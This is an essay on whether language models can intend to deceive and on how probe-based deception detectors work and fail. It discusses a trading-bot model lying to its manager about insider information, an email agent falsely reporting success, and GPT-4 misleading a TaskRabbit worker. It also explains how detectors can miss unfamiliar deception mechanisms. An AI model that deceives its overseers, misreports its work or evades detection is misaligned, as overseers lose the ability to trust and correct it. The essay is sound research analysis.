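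In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and have it play chess. One estimate puts a machine of this sort, including the equipment to copy itself, at about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to predict the next move. An observer who realised that the machine was playing chess could look for White's best move and would probably be right. The wish to win is a pattern in what all the cells do together, and no single cell or small group of cells contains it.

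Critics complain that the test is too generous. There are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and if every one that saves a few bits is real, the word "real" doesn't mean much. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system is a good example of the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This test would count against the lookup-table maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

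### Two interpreters and no deeper fact

Dennett's account leads to a more troubling kind of indeterminacy than Quine's rabbit example. Davidson had compared competing interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The two descriptions of the activation (3, 1) differed in this harmless way. Dennett argues that competing interpretations can also make different predictions about what will happen.

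In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. The accounts are broadly similar but differ on some points, so they sometimes lead to different predictions, and sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Each treats his own failures as noise, and neither can find anything in the other's successes that would improve his account. Brown might even predict that Ella will take her own life while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones was wrong about something terribly important, but over the years his account may have predicted her behaviour as well as Brown's. Dennett concludes that there could be two real patterns in what Ella does, and no deeper fact about which of them describes her real beliefs.

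He still counts an interpretation as wrong if it needs too many excuses. For example, someone might insist that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, because some fantasy she once had led her to mistake the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

The same thing could happen with a language model. In one well-known test, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. It receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. Suppose it often denies having any. Brown says the model is scheming to keep the profit and hide where it came from. Jones says it is playing the part it was given and writing whatever suits a story about a trader under pressure. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear which description is right.

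The two accounts usually predict the same answer, because a convincing story about a guilty trader contains the lies that a guilty trader would tell. They differ when, for example, the manager mentions that he has seen the phone records. A schemer might confess, since lying no longer works, while the story might be better if the trader brazened it out. Imagine that researchers run 900 variations of the test, that the model lies in about half of them, and that the predictions turn out like this:

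| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both accounts are right | 780 |
| Both are wrong | 60 |
| Only "scheming" is right | 30 |
| Only "playing the part" is right | 30 |

Each account is wrong in 90 runs, or 10%. As with the dots, listing the exceptions to either account takes about 422 bits, while listing all the answers takes 900. By Dennett's test both patterns are real and neither is better, so he would let observers choose the one that suits their purposes. A safety team might prefer "scheming" because it must not miss a lie, and a game company might prefer "playing the part". Such purposes are good reasons for choosing a description, but not for accusing a model of anything.

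The researchers should look more closely at the 60 runs where the accounts differ before they accept that nothing could decide between them. Suppose they find that "scheming" is right whenever the scenario is believable and "playing the part" is right whenever it is far-fetched. A third account, on which the model deceives when it takes the situation to be real, then gets all 60 right. It needs only about 318 bits for its exceptions and beats both others. Researchers run role-play experiments to find regularities of this kind. Dennett's indeterminacy applies only if no such regularities exist.

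Dennett considers whether looking inside Ella would settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones. He agrees that in the last moments before she acts, the internal details would favour Brown. But using them means giving up the intentional stance for a more laborious one, and both interpreters had agreed to treat such details as noise. This is a weaker reason to ignore internal details in language models, because researchers can record every activation on every run. Still, an activation that predicts Alpha's denial shows only that a denial is coming, and Brown and Jones can both explain why.

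### From a description to a detector

Angelou and Smith distinguish intentional from algorithmic descriptions of a model, in an argument that Smith and colleagues take up. An intentional description refers to beliefs, goals and plans, while an algorithmic description explains how the model computes its outputs. A deception detector built from activations measures something algorithmic, such as the activation along a direction, and its users infer something intentional. They therefore assume both that "it is deceiving us" is a good description of the model and that this description matches something algorithmic.

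Some model behaviors do have a separate internal state. For example, researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that reliably makes it refuse a request, so they can take a high value along that direction to mean that the model has decided to refuse. Deception might not work this way.

One possibility is that an intention to deceive consists of several simpler states. The model would need to represent the facts, keep track of what the user believes, predict how the user will interpret a report, and pursue some outcome. Each of these states could have its own direction, with no separate direction for deception. A detector would then have to look for the combination. This is hard because an honest teacher has the same states. She knows the answer, knows that her pupil has it wrong, predicts that a certain example would confuse him further, and picks a different one. A swindler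 who makes the same prediction uses the confusing example. The detector would therefore have to identify how the states are connected as well as whether they are active. Angelou and Smith still think this is the most practical approach, since researchers can study each ability separately.

A model could also have several mechanisms that do the same job. It might represent one fact in three slightly different ways, depending on how someone phrases the question. It might also cover up unfinished work through one mechanism when it reports on emails and another when it reports on code. A probe trained on the email reports would miss the lies about code. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler, more reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms like these.

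The most difficult possibility is that the model represents deception only tacitly, which means that the whole system represents it although no separate part does. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these are all organised, not another building.

Chess programs show how a tacit representation could work. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) considers AlphaZero, which combines a neural network for evaluating positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because, after a search 200 moves deep, the positions that follow A look better on average. The network explicitly represents how good some of these positions are, but the reason for preferring A is spread over the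 whole search and may not be readable at any single place in the program. A variable presumably records the choice of A, but not the reason for it. Similarly, a researcher who studies a lying model might find an activation that marks the coming false sentence and learn nothing about the model's aim.

A program of this kind can also have a habit without representing that habit anywhere. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it can attack. Smith and colleagues point out that a program might make discovered attacks so often that opponents can plan for them, even though it finds each one through a new search and uses no internal state for "discovered attack".

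Suppose a model searches through possible reports and picks the one with the highest score, and that report is often misleading. Users could learn to predict this even if the model has no internal state for "misleading". Whether the model is trying to mislead them depends on how it scores the reports. If it scores each report by what the user will then believe and do, the user's false belief is part of how the report achieves its result. If it scores each report only by the rating it will probably get, the false belief may be a side effect, and it would then be wrong to say that the model intends to deceive, even though the reports are the same.

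There is also a general reason to think that some knowledge has to be tacit. If a chess player moves her knight correctly by consulting an inner sentence that states the rule, she also has to know how to apply that sentence. If that takes a second sentence, she will need a third to apply the second, and so on for ever. At some point she must be able to apply a rule without consulting another sentence. Lewis Smith takes this argument from Dennett and applies it to neural networks. An "Arabic" feature doesn't fully explain how a model recognises Arabic, because we still have to explain what makes the feature respond to Arabic and what the network does with the result.

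Smith and colleagues consider it implausible that language models contain a tree search like AlphaZero's. They offer the example to show that tacit representation is possible. They also report that the most sophisticated deceptions known in 2025 relied on reasoning that the model wrote out. In such cases the plan is explicit in the text, so the worry applies mainly to models that can plan without writing the plan down.

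### The case for an explicit state

Many philosophers would object that a real intention must be something inside the system. Representationalists hold a similar view of belief, on which believing something requires an internal representation of it. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism, but grants in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant account of belief in recent academic philosophy. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he defends a rival account, on which believing something means being disposed to act and react in certain ways. For example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want one, and will be surprised if there isn't any. Moore and Botterill argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) that his version of dispositionalism is no real improvement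 on older ones.

Fodor held a strong form of representationalism, on which beliefs are like sentences written in the brain in a language of thought. Dennett presents the argument for this view as starting from the success of the intentional stance. If Brown can predict Ella, something must produce the pattern he relies on. The natural explanation is an orderly process inside her with some noise added, just as an orderly program printed the bar code and then added noise to it. If this is right, a model that really intends to deceive will always have an internal state for a detector to find.

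Dennett replies with a second set of panels. The first shows five evenly spaced, blurry bands of scattered black dots, each dense in the middle and thinner towards the sides. A program then picks a vertical strip of three dots at random, gives all three the colour that most of them already have, and repeats this many times. The blurry bands gradually turn into bars with fairly sharp edges. The program contains no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones, but the result looks much like a noisy bar code, which shows that a messy process can produce an orderly pattern.

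Dennett admits that a careful observer can tell the two kinds of panel apart, because the edges in the second kind are more often a dot out of place. Researchers could similarly try to tell whether a model has a single internal plan or a collection of separate habits. Either might produce misleading reports most of the time, but they should fail to do so in different cases.

Dennett's example of a restaurant sign suggests that a tacit intention can have effects, even though it may seem too insubstantial to cause anything. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The best way to predict this is to ask what passers-by will come to believe when they see the sign. The colour of the letters matters much less. We normally find out what causes what in this way, by changing one thing and seeing whether something else changes.

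Fodor's side has a better case for particular plans than for general tendencies. "It gets its queen out early" describes a habit, which a program can have without an internal statement of it. To mislead one user about one inbox, a model has to work with details, such as which emails are still there and what the user will conclude from the report. It probably couldn't do this reliably in new situations without representing some of those details. But it could represent them explicitly while its aim remained tacit. AlphaZero represents the board explicitly, but its "wish to win" consists in what its search is built to maximise. If a deceptive model worked this way, a researcher could find the number of deletions and a prediction about the user in its activations, but no separate representation of an aim to deceive.

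### The machine with all the answers

Block's look-up machine is the basis of the best-known argument that behaviour can't settle the matter. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who go through every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep all those in which one side always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, they might answer as his Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

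1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types out the next line.
3. The user replies. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one, types out its next line, and carries on in this way until the hour is over.

The machine converses as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

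Suppose also that Aunt Bertha has broken a vase and doesn't want anyone to know. The machine will deny it, change the subject, and blame the cat. We could predict this by assuming that the machine wants to hide the accident, yet it is hard to believe that a list of sentences wants anything. A probe would not help either because, as Smith and colleagues note about a similar table, the stored lies presumably have nothing in common that a classifier could use to find more of them.

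Block estimates that the machine would need around $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe, so one could object that nobody could build it. He answers that it only needs to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A defender of the behavioural view could add a condition, adapted from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must give sensible replies without searching such a vast number of possibilities. Block points out that this concedes his claim, because the condition is about what happens inside the system.

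Others accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we find this out, we stop admiring his chess, but we haven't redefined anything. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

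Block's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that a system has an intention whenever attributing one successfully predicts its behaviour. "It is hiding the accident" is a short and accurate description of what the table does, so by Dennett's test the pattern is real. Dennett's followers must either accept that the table has intentions or add some condition about how it works inside. But the argument gives less support to Fodor, because Block rules out only one way of producing behaviour and insists that Martians who think very differently from us could still be intelligent. One can agree with him about the table and still hold that a planning system has intentions that no single part of it represents.

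Language models aren't look-up tables, but a model could still have some stock replies. If the email agent ends every job with a memorised announcement of success, its false report resembles a line from Aunt Bertha's table. Researchers who discovered this would have good evidence that the agent didn't intend to mislead, even if they had never looked for a deception state.

### When a detector stays silent

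A detector can work on new cases only if deceptive reports have something internal in common, though this need not be an intention. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which works on people, as far as it works at all, because liars are more likely to be under stress. Lying might have a similar side effect in a model that a probe could use. But if a model deceives in several ways, and only some of them have the side effect, the detector will miss the others.

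Suppose that 10% of a model's reports are deceptive and that 60% of these come from the mechanism in the detector's training examples. The detector catches 90% of those and none of the rest, and it gives a false alarm on 5% of honest reports. It therefore misses 46% of the deceptive reports, and

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.46}{0.10 \times 0.46 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 5\%$$

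If the detector doesn't flag a report, the probability that the report is deceptive falls from 10% to 5%. But a researcher who had tested the detector only on the familiar mechanism would think it misses 10% of deceptive reports and calculate a probability of about 1%. The test results wouldn't reveal the error, because all deceptive examples in the test came from the mechanism the detector can find.

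Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing all their features and checking that none is dangerous. Lewis Smith objects that this works only if a model represents everything explicitly. Finding a representation of a deceptive plan can show that something is wrong, but a model may be dishonest even if a complete list of its features includes no such plan. Similarly, a complete list of AlphaZero's features wouldn't have to include every trap it sets.

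If "it is trying to mislead its manager" predicts Alpha's answers better than any other explanation, that is a reason to take the description seriously, and perhaps to keep the model away from real trades. But it doesn't guarantee that the model has a deception feature that researchers could find and switch off. They may have to change the model's goals or how it plans, and then check whether the lies stop.

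## What would count as a belief or an intention in a language model?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists can match even when something has gone wrong, as when both include butter but the man has margarine in his basket. The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper picked up the wrong packet, so changing his list wouldn't fix his.

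A shopper's list and a detective's list of what the shopper buys can contain the same words, but they have different roles. The shopper's list determines what goes into the basket, whereas the contents of the basket determine what goes on the detective's list. A theory of content could explain why both lists are about butter, but not why only the shopper's is a plan. Functionalism, a common view in the philosophy of mind, also distinguishes mental states by their roles. It holds that a state is a belief or an intention because of what causes it, what it causes and how it combines with other states, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer.

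Even if we were sure that some state of the email agent had the content "the user will think that the emails are gone", the state could be either a prediction or an aim. A prediction should change with the evidence, so it should weaken if the user turns out to be suspicious. An aim should instead make the agent try harder to convince a suspicious user, perhaps by inventing a list of deleted threads.

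*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method for classifying states as beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers would list the typical functions of each, then classify a state as one of the three if it fitted only that list. The paper argues that this is difficult to do with interpretability tools even in paradigm cases, and that researchers also need behavioural evidence.

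### The role of an intention to deceive

Suppose that an agent does something with a listener in view, such as sending a report, and let *p* be a statement such as "the emails are gone". The agent intends to deceive the listener about *p* if:

1. it takes *p* to be false;
2. it aims at the listener's believing *p*;
3. it acts as it does because it expects the act to bring this belief about.

Someone who passes on the wrong train time by mistake doesn't meet condition 1, and a novelist doesn't meet condition 2. Condition 3 excludes accidents. A dealer might want a customer to think a car is new, but call it "new" by a slip of the tongue rather than because of that wish. The act doesn't have to be a false statement, so Mary's true answer about Valentino qualifies.

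Condition 3 also gives us a prediction. Let $V$ be the value to the agent of the listener's believing *p*, and let $c$ be the extra cost of a misleading report, such as the risk of getting caught. If $B$ stands for "the listener believes *p*", the agent does better to mislead only when

$$V\,[\,P(B \mid \text{mislead}) - P(B \mid \text{be honest})\,] > c$$

With $V = 10$ and $c = 2$, three kinds of listener might compare as follows:

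| Listener | Chance of believing *p* after a misleading report | Chance after an honest report | Gain from misleading | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
| User who has read the deletion log | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| User who will believe *p* whatever the agent reports | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A speaker has no reason to deceive a listener who already knows the truth or who is certain to believe the falsehood anyway.

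The prediction holds only if the agent realises what the listener knows, and only if misleading the listener has some downside for the agent. An agent may also have other reasons to make a false statement, as the frightened witness did. So if the agent keeps making a false report to a user who has seen the log, something other than an intention to deceive is causing it, but the agent might still intend to deceive users who haven't seen the log.

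### Four criteria for a belief

An agent can't take *p* to be false unless it has something like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as one. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks that rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it. But researchers can read and edit its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a state that tags sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

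- Accuracy: the state is usually right about questions to which the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and harmless rewording shouldn't change either figure.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for every subject, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as an agent relies on its beliefs, to work out what to write.

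A state can meet one criterion and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. But none of these statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. What the probes detected met the accuracy criterion on the original sentences but failed the coherence criterion, so it is hard to regard it as a belief.

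Coherence isn't enough to make an internal state a belief either. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a state that classified a sentence and its negation consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties other than truth would meet this test, such as "most Westerners believe this". A lie detector that tracked that property would wrongly flag an honest model whenever the model corrected a popular myth.

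Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did better by testing whether a model uses the directions that separate true from false statements. After finding such directions, they edited the model's activations along them to see whether its own true-or-false answers got worse. But the best direction for positively worded statements about cities differed from the best one for negatively worded statements. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They say a model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but would have no single state from which researchers could read them.

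Uniformity matters a great deal for the email agent. Researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answer and expect the model to know it too, which in practice means settled facts, such as those about capital cities. The agent would have formed its belief about its deletions during the run. Researchers can use a truth direction found with capital cities to detect that belief only if the model stores both kinds of belief in the same way. The belief would also have to last from the agent's final query until it writes the report, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what kind of stability over time their criteria should require.

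Even a state that met all four criteria would establish only condition 1, since accurate beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker.

### Acting for the sake of an outcome

An intention has to direct action, as the shopper's list does. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, including a directive function and a role in planning. He finds that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. He also discusses the paper in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*.

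A state could have several of these properties and still not be an intention to deceive. Suppose that when the email agent runs out of queries, one of its states determines that its report will announce success. Editing this state makes the agent admit failure instead, so the state directs what the agent does. It may also guide planning, if the agent chooses its opening sentences to lead up to the announcement. We could then reasonably say that the agent intends to announce success. But if the state stays the same whatever the user knows or is likely to conclude, it isn't aimed at the user's beliefs and doesn't meet condition 2.

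Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer critics who think that these models produce text without intending anything by it. They reply that, in one sense of "intent", a model intends what it writes if the text comes from an internal representation of its meaning, and that language models do turn internal states into language. This may be true, but it applies equally to honest and dishonest reports. Deception requires intent in a more demanding sense, which Piantadosi and Hill also mention and which involves goal-directed planning.

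Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of goals. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In symbols, if the agent chose $a$ over $a'$, it intended the outcome $o$ when

$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \mid o \text{ is guaranteed})$$

For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn. The full definition also covers agents who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself.

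This definition distinguishes two interpretations of the email agent that charity and naturalness could not separate. Suppose first that the agent wants the user to believe that the emails are gone. With the numbers from the table, a misleading report is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to the agent, and an honest one is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If we guarantee the user's belief, the honest report is worth 10, which is more than 7, so the agent intended the belief.

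Now suppose the agent's only goal is to have the task marked complete, and the app does this automatically, with the same probabilities, when it processes the report. Guaranteeing the user's belief still leaves the honest report worth 1, so the false belief was a side effect, like Alice's car.

If the user marks the task complete after reading the report, the agent gets what it wants through the user's false belief. If the user were certain to hold that belief whatever the report said, an honest report would serve the agent just as well, so by the definition the agent intended the belief. This is the right result, since swindlers intend to deceive their customers even though they usually care only about being paid. Ward and colleagues make the same point about a robot that intends to fetch coffee and so also intends the steps on the way, such as getting the beans and preventing anyone from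 switching it off.

Researchers can't usually look up an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition of intention that depends only on behaviour. Under this version, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. They apply it to a system that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When those researchers put the coin right in front of the player, the system still ran to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many different places did change course.

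They also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another test, the method gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the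 added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. The same problem could arise if we tell the email agent that its user can see the log, because the agent might take this as a hint that someone is checking its work.

The behavioural version is guaranteed to agree with the original only if the agent always does what is best for it, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. GPT-4 fits this description roughly at most. The tests are also only demonstrations on single exchanges.

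An earlier paper by Ward and other colleagues bases a definition of deception on this account of intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition, under which one agent deceives another about *p* if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes *p*, and the first doesn't believe *p*. The definition treats belief, like intention, as a matter of behaviour. An agent believes *p* if it acts as though it had observed that *p* is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that *p* is false.

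They illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An attacker, who can't tell which, wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is standing its ground if strong and retreating if weak. The attacker attacks only defenders who retreat, so a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for standing its ground. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would get 3 points by retreating, so it bluffs in order to prevent an attack. Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple agent on this game, and it learned to bluff. When they added a program that checked each new strategy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones, the agent learned the best honest strategy.

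The restated definition, however, is too broad. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of umbrellas, and a customer buys one because it is cheap and because he wrongly expects rain. The shopkeeper intended the purchase and doesn't expect rain herself, so by the definition she has deceived him about the weather, even though she never mentioned it. Conditions 2 and 3 exclude this case because they require an aim concerning the listener's belief.

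### The network, the assistant and the character

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a dishonest car dealer and types the customer's lines. The dealer swears that the gearbox is perfect. The one who intends to deceive, if there is one, could be the network, which can generate the lines of any character. It could also be the assistant, the character that developers train the network to produce by default, or the dealer, whom the assistant is playing on request.

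The prediction about informed listeners helps here because the candidates have different listeners. The dealer is talking to the customer in the story. If the customer mentions that he is a mechanic and has already taken the gearbox apart, we would expect the dealer to stop lying about it. The assistant is talking to the user, who asked for a dishonest dealer and knew about the gearbox from the start. The assistant has no reason to deceive the user about it, yet the lie continues. So if anyone here intends to deceive, it is the dealer.

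In the email case, nobody asked the model to play a character, and the report went to the real user. If the false report depends on what that user knows, the intention belongs to the assistant. An intention of the network would have to show up in several of its characters, for example if the assistant, the dealer and others all misled developers about the same subject.

Millière and Buckner discuss a case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it asked a freelance worker on TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. In the reasoning that the testers had prompted it to write, GPT-4 noted that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and it then misled him. Millière and Buckner observe that the apparent intention depended entirely on a goal supplied by people. But we wouldn't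 excuse a salesman's lies just because his manager had set the sales target. Under functionalism, it doesn't matter where a goal comes from, as long as the agent pursues it in the right way.

A bigger problem is that models can behave very differently after a small change in the prompt, which makes it hard to say that they have stable goals. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem doesn't care about chess. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behavior, and that a model that contradicts itself may sometimes be lying.

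These replies have very different consequences for safety. If each conversation has its own agent, an intention to deceive in one conversation is little evidence about the next, whereas we may learn a great deal from a single well-understood lie if all conversations share a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose between the replies, and they consider it an open question whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough.

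### Is it only make-believe?

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that a chatbot is a fictional character and that its words literally mean nothing. On this view, the text a program produces is a prop. Users imagine that someone is speaking to them, much as a theatre audience can imagine that an actor's banana is a dagger. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and concluded that such programs could delude normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a play, and may just have wanted privacy.

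On this view, "the assistant meant to mislead the user" is true only within the game, like "Brutus stabbed Caesar". That seems right for the car dealer, but less plausible for an agent that has access to a real inbox and leaves a real person with a false belief about what is in it. Mallory could reply that props have real effects too, and that we can use make-believe to learn about the prop, as when someone finds an Italian town by imagining the country as a boot. Talking about the agent's intentions might then be a vivid way to say something true about the software.

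Mallory's main argument concerns users and gives a good reason not to call them deluded, but it doesn't show that the software has no intentions. Mallory draws that claim largely from existing theories of meaning, applies the account only to the chatbots of the time, and allows that later systems might have intentions. Mallory also treats the contents of a network's internal states as a separate question, so someone who considers the assistant a fiction could still ask whether a direction in the network's activations plays the role of an aim.

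Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A language model has no such intention, they argue, so there is no fact about what "bat" means in its output. We give the text a meaning ourselves, as we might if an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence.

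They don't demand that speakers consciously form intentions. Sita has an implicit intention to say something if her thought of it explains why she says it. This is a functional condition, so it is partly an empirical question whether a language model could meet it. Their reasons for a negative answer are not all equally good:

- They argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means. This is true when the word enters the network, but in each layer, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the list takes in information from the preceding words. After a question about flying mammals, the numbers at "bat" can differ a good deal from those in a conversation about baseball.
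- They point out that training rewards a model only for predicting text, and infer that any beliefs it has concern which tokens go together. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this kind of inference. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, yet it produced creatures that keep track of the truth about many other things.
- They note that a model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question in incompatible ways. Sita can also choose among different words, but all of them would express the same thought. This is a better objection, because a model that denied and admitted the same failure at random wouldn't be pursuing an aim. But it depends on how the model behaves. If its reports vary in wording but mislead only users who can't check, the randomness does no harm to the attribution.

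If a language model's outputs were meaningless, it would follow that models can't lie. This wouldn't show that they can't deceive, because deception doesn't require statements. Nor would meaningful outputs show that a model has intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory on which a model's words have meaning because of their function, and replies that this leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally.

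In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived rather than intrinsic, somewhat as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who use it, and that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how the models work. But a complete description at one level doesn't exclude a true description at another. For example, the rule of the Game of Life fully describes Dennett's chess-playing machine, but the machine is still playing chess. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which may well require more than the three conditions, so a model could meet all three without deserving any blame.

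### Deception without intent

One way to avoid these disputes is to define deception without referring to intent, as biologists already do. The females of some firefly species copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The flash counts as deceptive because it makes the males behave as if a mate were waiting, and because the trait has lasted by getting the females food. Similarly, a model's overconfident reports might persist because raters believed them and gave them high scores.

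Other proposals are based on a system's effects on people. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Williams and colleagues cite Tarsney (2025) for the option to call a model deceptive if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misinterpret, whatever its internal motivations.

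Such definitions work well for measuring harm. Suppose two models each send reports to 10,000 users a month, and surveys find that 4% of one model's users and 1% of the other's have a false belief about what got done. The worse model misleads 300 more people a month, and its developer can start to fix this without a theory of intention.

But, as Williams and colleagues object, these definitions don't help us interpret a model's internal states. Suppose the email agent sends the same false report about two identical inboxes to two users, one who believes it and one who has already read the log. If we judge by effects, the agent deceived only the first user. Yet if the text the agent received contained nothing about what either user knew, its activations were identical in both runs, and no probe could distinguish them.

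A definition that requires a persistent pattern gives both reports the same label, but that label describes the model's behaviour over many runs rather than what happened in either run. A probe trained on such labels could succeed by detecting whatever tends to confuse users, such as jargon or a reassuring tone. The firefly definition has a similar drawback, because the finished model's activations don't show why a behaviour lasted.

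## What do probes trained to detect deception pick up?

Training a probe to detect deception takes many examples of lies, and many researchers instruct models to lie because that is the easiest way to get them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares how often models lie when they have only an incentive and when they are instructed to lie. In one test condition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time with the incentive alone and 88% of the time under instructions. But developers mostly worry about lies that nobody asked for, and a probe trained on instructed lies may have learned to recognise the instruction.

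### Training and scoring a probe

The training data are activations with labels, where $y = 1$ means "deceptive" and $y = 0$ means "honest". A linear probe computes a probability $p$ from an activation, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_j \big[\, y_j \log p_j + (1 - y_j) \log (1 - p_j) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

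The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on quirks of a few examples. Researchers also have to choose which layer and text positions to read activations from, and how to combine the scores from many positions into one, such as by taking the average or the maximum.

Researchers then test the probe on new examples. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result near 0 means the probe scores the honest answer higher in almost every pair.

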